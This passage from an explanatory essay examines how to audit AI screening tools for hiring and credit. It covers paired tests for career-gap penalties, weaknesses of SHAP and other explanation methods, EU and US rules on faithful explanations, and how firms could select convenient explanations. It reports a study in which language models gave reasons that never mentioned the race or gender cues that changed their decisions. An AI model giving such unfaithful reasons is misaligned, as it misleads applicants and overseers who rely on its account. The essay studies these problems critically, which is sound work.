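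Running Dana's own file 20 times with the gap and 20 times without it would tell her more. If she advances 4 times with the gap and 15 times without it, the gap clearly matters in her case. If she advances 9 times with it and 11 times without, she is close to the threshold, and luck may have decided the result. Neither outcome shows that she would have got the job, since she would still have had to beat the other applicants at interview.

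The gap may still have harmed the applicants in the 362 files whose decision didn't change. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, and MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. An auditor should therefore record scores as well as decisions, particularly if the employer later ranks people by score.

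Averages can also hide large differences between individuals. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. But when they removed two qualifications from an IT worker's CV, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Nadar was one of the surnames associated with those groups. The full CV had scored 85 under both names. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples aren't evidence of bias against a group, but a real applicant could still lose an interview because of such a difference.

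### Flaws that nobody suspects

The invented employer tested career gaps because Dana complained. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when nobody has such a suspicion. The researchers deliberately trained flawed image models. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray from a child who hadn't reached puberty, so the model learned to use the tag instead of the bones.

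When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged X-rays, attribution heatmaps highlighted it. With only untagged X-rays, the explanations didn't reliably distinguish the flawed model from a sound one. The heatmaps also often highlighted the tag for a model that didn't use it. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who hadn't been warned about possible flaws, the median answer for a flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model.

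Of the people who had been warned, only those using a method called TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user chooses in advance, so it is suited to testing a suspicion the user already has.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain more information than people can see. For each of several flaws, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models, then trained a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a flawed or a sound model. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

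This shows that the information is present, but not that an auditor could use it to discover an unknown flaw. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of the flaw it was meant to detect, and an employer with one vendor's tool has no collection of flawed and sound versions on which to train one.

These experiments used images, but auditors of hiring tools face much the same difficulty as with the untagged X-rays. An auditor could read a thousand explanations for applicants without career gaps and learn nothing about how the tool treats gaps. Auditors have to get their suspicions from elsewhere, such as complaints, discrimination law, recruiters' experience or an automated search like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) imagine hiring managers inspecting a screening model's internal workings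 for signs that it relies on names or locations. Their proposal is speculative, and they didn't test it on hiring.

### Using a factor and being right to use it

The audit shows that the tool uses career gaps, but not whether people with gaps do the job worse. Researchers often confuse these two claims. Ragodos and colleagues reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% treated explanations of a model as findings about the world, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied.

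To see how misleading this could be, they simulated loan decisions with a known rule. In one case, being married slightly helped an applicant under the rule, but SHAP gave it a negative value. They then created 100 simpler datasets with independent inputs and no noise. On datasets with more than 20 inputs, SHAP usually gave the correct sign less than half the time, and LIME did little better than guessing.

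Some of the problems arise because people misread SHAP's shares. Like Dana's shares, these depend on how the applicant differs from the average, so a low credit score gets a negative share even though a higher score would help. Dividing each share by that difference greatly improved the results. But problems remained even when the neural network predicted almost perfectly, because a model can predict correctly while using the inputs differently from the true rule.

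An employer that wants to know whether career gaps matter for job performance therefore needs the separate evidence that Oh and Jin call for. That evidence could come from an established theory, from similar systems whose workings are known, or from a direct experiment. To run the experiment, the employer would hire some people with gaps whom the tool rejected and compare their work with that of other employees.

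*BiasLab* (2026) reports no known study that directly establishes whether people with career gaps perform as well as others once hired, since most research concerns stigma and lost wages. *BiasLab* also asked ten language models, and all ten leaned towards saying that people with gaps perform equally well. Their answers don't settle the question, and only a paired test can show whether the same models would treat gaps neutrally when screening CVs.

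Castleman and colleagues define a valid screening tool as one whose decisions depend on relevant qualifications and not on irrelevant details. To test whether qualifications affected decisions, they started with CVs that met a job's requirements, then removed some required qualifications or added preferred ones. When the CVs differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 50% to 59%. Most models' errors were failures to choose either candidate.

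Castleman and colleagues tested the second requirement by giving models pairs of CVs with the same qualifications but different signs of race or gender. The correct response was to choose neither, and most models did so less than 90% of the time.

A model that is good at finding the stronger candidate can still favour some demographic groups when candidates are equally strong. Claude Sonnet 4 did so, although it was the best at finding the stronger candidate. GPT-5 was slightly worse at that task but showed almost no difference between groups.

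These tests take the job description as the standard. If an employer lists a pointless requirement, a model that enforces it will score well. Castleman and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. Scores fell by an average of 0.09 when they used real CVs from Reddit. Their framework also can't determine whether a career gap is relevant, because someone has to classify it as relevant or irrelevant before the test begins.

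### From influence to discrimination

A factor can affect decisions and be a poor guide to job performance without being unlawful. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) describes how US law handles a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, such as women. The claimant must first show a difference in outcomes. Courts and regulators often use the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

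The effect of a gap in the invented audit would barely show under the four-fifths rule. If 30% of women and 10% of men had such a gap, and the two groups were otherwise alike, 38.2% of women and 39.1% of men would advance, making the women's rate 98% of the men's. The tool could easily pass an audit of group outcomes, even though the paired test showed clear evidence of an effect on people with gaps.

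Yu and colleagues try to separate the ways gender or race can affect a score. One is through qualifications, which they measure by education and years of experience, and another is through names and addresses, which can stand in for race or gender. They count any remaining effect as direct. They created 60,884 CVs based on US population statistics and examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and protected characteristic.

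In 6 of the 120, a direct effect and an indirect effect were opposite and nearly cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have shown no clear difference. In another 6, the only clear effect was through qualifications, which an employer might be able to defend. In 53, qualifications had an effect and so did names or addresses, so only part of the difference might be defensible.

The results depend on how the researchers sorted the routes. They found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the CV didn't state the person's race or gender. That effect must have come from something else in the CV, so "direct" can't mean that the model simply read the person's race or gender. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check their estimates against a known true level of bias, and that deciding which routes are fair is a legal and social judgement.

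Career gaps are particularly hard to classify. Parental leave reduces years of experience, which Yu and colleagues count as a qualification, but a gap can also reveal that the applicant is probably a mother. The paired test held Dana's jobs and total experience fixed, so the employer can't defend the penalty by saying she had worked for less time. The employer would need evidence that the gap itself predicts worse performance, and *BiasLab* suggests such evidence would be hard to find.

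### Correcting the decisions and the tool

The employer can correct past decisions without knowing exactly which applicants the gap harmed. If 600 real applicants had similar gaps and the audit's rates apply to them, the tool rejected about 390. Rereading all their files would be slow, but the employer could rerun each file without the gap, and a recruiter could start with the roughly 42 applicants who then advance. The gap would have caused about 27 of those rejections and chance about 15, though those 15 applicants were also close enough to the threshold to deserve another look.

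A simple correction may be enough, such as removing career gaps from the text the tool receives or telling it to ignore them, but job dates can still reveal a gap. Roy and colleagues also warn that changing the prompt, model or screening rules can alter behaviour approved in an earlier audit. The employer should therefore repeat the paired test on new files, and include some pairs in which one CV lacks a required qualification, to check that the tool still detects relevant omissions.

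## Explanations given to rejected applicants

An employer can run a paired test and learn that its tool penalises career gaps. Dana can't run one, because she has only her own CV and no access to the tool. Her only explanation is the rejection email, which gives "limited depth of experience" as the reason.

### What an applicant can do with a reason

Dana might use the reason to correct a mistake, contest the decision, find out whether the employer discriminated against her, or improve her chances next time. The reason would be unfaithful if the gap, rather than her experience, lowered her score.

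An explanation may help a rejected applicant correct a mistake. If the rejection email puts her experience at three years, she can see that the tool missed her two years of freelance work, whether or not they would have affected her score. But she will check only the facts the email mentions. If the tool also misread a date and turned her fourteen-month employment gap into a four-year one, she has no reason to look for that error. A copy of the data the tool took from her CV would be more useful for finding mistakes than an explanation.

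Whether Dana can contest the decision depends on how the employer handles her objection. A recruiter who sets aside the stated reason and rereads her file may change the decision, so even a false reason can lead to a second review. But if the recruiter instead adds the two missing years and reruns the tool, the result will probably be the same.

The other two uses fail. More experience won't stop the tool from marking Dana down for the gap, and if the gap was parental leave, the email leaves out the fact that might have made her suspect discrimination.

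A faithful reason doesn't guarantee that she can improve either, since the employer may replace the tool or receive stronger applications next year.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

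Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, because it mentions such an explanation only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court calls CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false. It worried that the right to such information would be worthless if companies could give incorrect information and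 nobody could check it.

The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In effect, this requires the explanation to be faithful, so a reason that would merely have justified the refusal is not enough. If the refusal was based on a different assessment from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the assessment behind the refusal.

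The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but that the company must explain even a complex model. It suggested that an adequate explanation might tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

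CK did not get the means to check the explanation herself. An expert in the Austrian case had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule over a year. The CJEU didn't adopt this proposal. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A false explanation breaks the law, but an applicant will usually need an official to discover that it is false. This can take years. CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU ruled on what the company had to tell her.

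These rights cover decisions based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on the score. The same argument might apply to a hiring score, though the case concerned credit. If a recruiter really weighed Dana's whole file, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

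### The AI Act and its dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by also covering decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, university admissions and credit scoring, but not research or business grants. Someone who believes that such a decision has significantly harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

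Article 86 doesn't expressly require explanations to be faithful. A court is unlikely to consider a false account of the system's role meaningful, but it is less clear that the organisation must explain the score. An employer might argue that it has complied if it truthfully tells Dana that the tool ranked her 140th and that a recruiter read only the first 100 files, even though this doesn't explain why she ranked 140th.

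Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but its main rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply to hiring, admissions or credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules in July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

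Article 86 may already apply. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that no system falls under Article 86 yet. Even an employer that accepts the duty to explain may find it hard to fulfil, because vendors don't have to make their tools' output interpretable until December 2027.

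### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty applies only to credit, so it wouldn't help Dana with a job application.

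The US rules state the requirement of faithfulness most plainly of these laws. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. The notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short and help them find errors.

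The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying how many more years she would need. The counterfactual that the CJEU described would include that number.

In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a circular stating that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. A second circular followed in 2023. The CFPB withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the withdrawal didn't affect. In 2026, the CFPB removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results. It kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of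 a protected characteristic.

### Deciding which reason is the principal one

To obey the law, a lender has to work out which reasons were the principal ones. The official interpretation gives two example methods, which are to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed.

Dana's points table shows that the two methods can disagree even when anyone can follow the model. Compared with all applicants, she lost 9 points for experience and 5 for the missing certificate, so her principal reason is experience. Suppose the applicants who scored exactly 70 averaged three and a half years of experience and 21 points on the skills test, and 80% of them held the certificate. Compared with them, Dana lost 3 points for experience and 8 for the certificate, so her principal reason is the certificate.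 Both answers are arithmetically correct, but the second is more useful to her because the certificate would have got her an interview, whereas another year of experience would not.

Shanklin and colleagues also prefer comparing the rejected applicant with people who barely passed. A refusal notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and this comparison shows where she fell short.

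Researchers' tests of faithfulness disagree as well. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight of them, including these two:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Here s measures how strongly the model supports its decision on the application x, and R is the set of factors that the explanation cites. The first test removes the cited factors, and the explanation counts as faithful if s drops by a large amount. The second test removes all the other factors, and the explanation counts as faithful if s drops by only a small amount.

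They can conflict, as in Omar's case. He had neither a strong reference nor a pass on the test, but the employer tells him only that he lacked a strong reference. Let s be 1 if the model rejects him and 0 if it accepts him, and let "removing" a fault mean repairing it.

| Rule | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) | Sufficiency (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants need both | 1 − 1 = 0, fails | 1 − 1 = 0, passes |
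| Either one is enough | 1 − 0 = 1, passes | 1 − 0 = 1, fails |

Under the first rule, the missing reference was enough to keep Omar out, but a better reference wouldn't have got him in. Under the second, a better reference would have got him in, even though lacking one wasn't enough to keep him out. The employer's sentence could mean either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither test is the single correct measure of faithfulness, because nobody can test an explanation until someone has decided what it means.

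Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing refusal notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved profile and uses Shapley values to give each factor a share of the gap between their scores. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

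In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk (measured in log-odds), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
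| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would cite late payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant needs to lower her risk by 3.5 points to get the loan. Fixing either cited factor alone wouldn't be enough, but fixing either of the others would. If the credit bureau had misreported her use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check that figure.

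Ranking factors by the last column would solve this problem, but it would miss a penalty that either of two faults can trigger. If the 4-point penalty applied to anyone with either fault, an applicant with both could not remove it by correcting only one. Both faults would therefore score 0 in that column, and the notice would omit the largest penalty in the file.

If a legal standard requires only accuracy, regulators would still have to specify whom the lender should compare the applicant with, what the lender claims when it cites a factor, and how it should treat factors that act together. Regulation B requires no particular method, so lenders largely make these choices themselves.

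### The conflict of interest

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) is mainly about that freedom. When developers use an explanation to debug a model, everyone who produces or reads it wants it to be right. But a bank that refuses a loan has different interests from its customer, who may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. A company may also worry less about its reputation with a rejected applicant, who may never come back, than with someone it deals with regularly.

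A bank that rejects an applicant can choose from many explanations, because several attributions or counterfactuals can fit one decision. The bank also controls the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues report that a model trained on German credit data had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The bank could send the one least likely to cause a complaint. Rerunning the applicant's file through the model would confirm whichever one the bank chose, because all of them are true of the model.

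Whoever gives the explanation can also choose comparison data that produce a convenient result. In an invented dataset with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of a SHAP attribution from one feature to another by comparing the applicant with her own group instead of everybody. If a model used sex as an input, comparing a woman only with other women would give sex an attribution of exactly zero, because everyone in the comparison would be the same sex.

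These examples, one from a small public dataset and one from invented data, show that a company could pick a convenient explanation, but they aren't evidence that lenders or employers do so. Many employers have little choice in practice, since they pass on whatever their vendor's tool supplies.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that checking the explanations would help. An examiner can't tell whether an explanation has anything to do with the model unless she can submit files to it. Once she can, they argue, she should ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination herself, using tests the company didn't design.

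A regulator could stop a bank from picking its favourite from 100 counterfactuals by setting the comparison group, the method and the number of reasons before any applications arrive, but the bank could still choose its model. In another of Bordt and colleagues' experiments, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a case where they agreed. A company can also change how its model scores combinations of details that no real applicant has, which can alter the explanations without changing real decisions.

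Letting outsiders test the model is a better answer, and Bordt and colleagues support it. But they go too far when they call explanations useless once outsiders have access. An explanation commits the company to a claim about a particular person, which an examiner can check by rerunning her file. A test of average outcomes might miss her case. In CK's case, the company's statement helped to expose the problem, because the good credit standing it reported didn't fit with the refusal of a €10 contract.

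Bordt and colleagues see interpretable or similarly constrained models as the only solution for anyone unwilling to leave the company any discretion. As Dana's table shows, an employer with such a model could still choose which reason to put in the email. But if Dana could see the whole table, she wouldn't have to rely on the employer's choice.

### What an explanation can prove about discrimination

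Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) reach a similar conclusion about EU discrimination law in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*. They consider post-hoc explanations useful in many cases, but think they should not be the only guarantee that a model's outcomes are fair.

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An organisation discriminates directly when it treats someone less favourably on a protected ground, for example by marking down applicants for being women. It discriminates indirectly when it applies a criterion that looks neutral, such as an unbroken career, but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In both cases, the claimant has to compare how the organisation treated her group with how it treated others. An applicant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer.

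In a summary of the paper (2022), El-Sharif explains that post-hoc methods aren't designed to compare outcomes between groups. If a faithful attribution showed that Dana lost 7 points for her career gap, she would have a valuable lead. But she would still need the employer's figures showing that the gap rule affects more women than men, which an explanation of one score doesn't contain.

An explanation that doesn't mention sex proves even less. Vale and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods can't show that discrimination is absent, because the methods are approximate and sometimes unstable. For example, the language models in Karvonen and Marks's study never mentioned race or gender in 63 changed decisions. An employer therefore shouldn't be able to defend itself by showing that its rejection emails all cite experience.

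### Why applicants' approval is not evidence

Another reason for organisations to send explanations is that applicants like them. *Rejected by an AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 921 people of working age in Austria. Participants imagined applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, having a rather unpleasant interview and being rejected. Half read that an AI chatbot had conducted the interview and chosen the candidates for the next round, and half read that a human recruiter had. In each half, some people got no explanation, while others learned that the top candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field, as well as senior management and industry experience.

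On a scale from 1 to 5, people who dealt with the AI rated the fairness of the outcome at 1.86 without the explanation and 2.18 with it. People who dealt with a human recruiter who gave no explanation also rated it at 2.18. The AI with the explanation scored higher than that recruiter on how respectfully the company had treated the applicant (2.21 against 2.06) and on willingness to recommend the company (1.86 against 1.75).

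An explanation from the recruiter improved ratings of the process and the treatment, but made no clear difference to the perceived fairness of the outcome. Explanations raised ratings of outcome and treatment significantly more for the AI than for the recruiter. All these average ratings were below the middle of the scale, so the explanations only made people less dissatisfied. The unpleasant interview probably kept the ratings low.

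The ratings are not evidence that explanations are faithful, because the researchers wrote the explanation themselves and no model had scored anyone. Participants couldn't have known whether it described a real decision, so they were judging whether it sounded like a fair reason. An employer could presumably get the same improvement by giving the sentence about 15 years of experience to an applicant whom its tool had rejected because of a career gap.

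The experiment didn't test how people react to a true but objectionable reason. If the employer told Dana that its tool had marked her down for parental leave, she would probably rate the decision as less fair than if the employer had cited her experience. She would also have a reason to complain. An employer that chose explanations based on applicants' fairness ratings could therefore end up preferring the false one.
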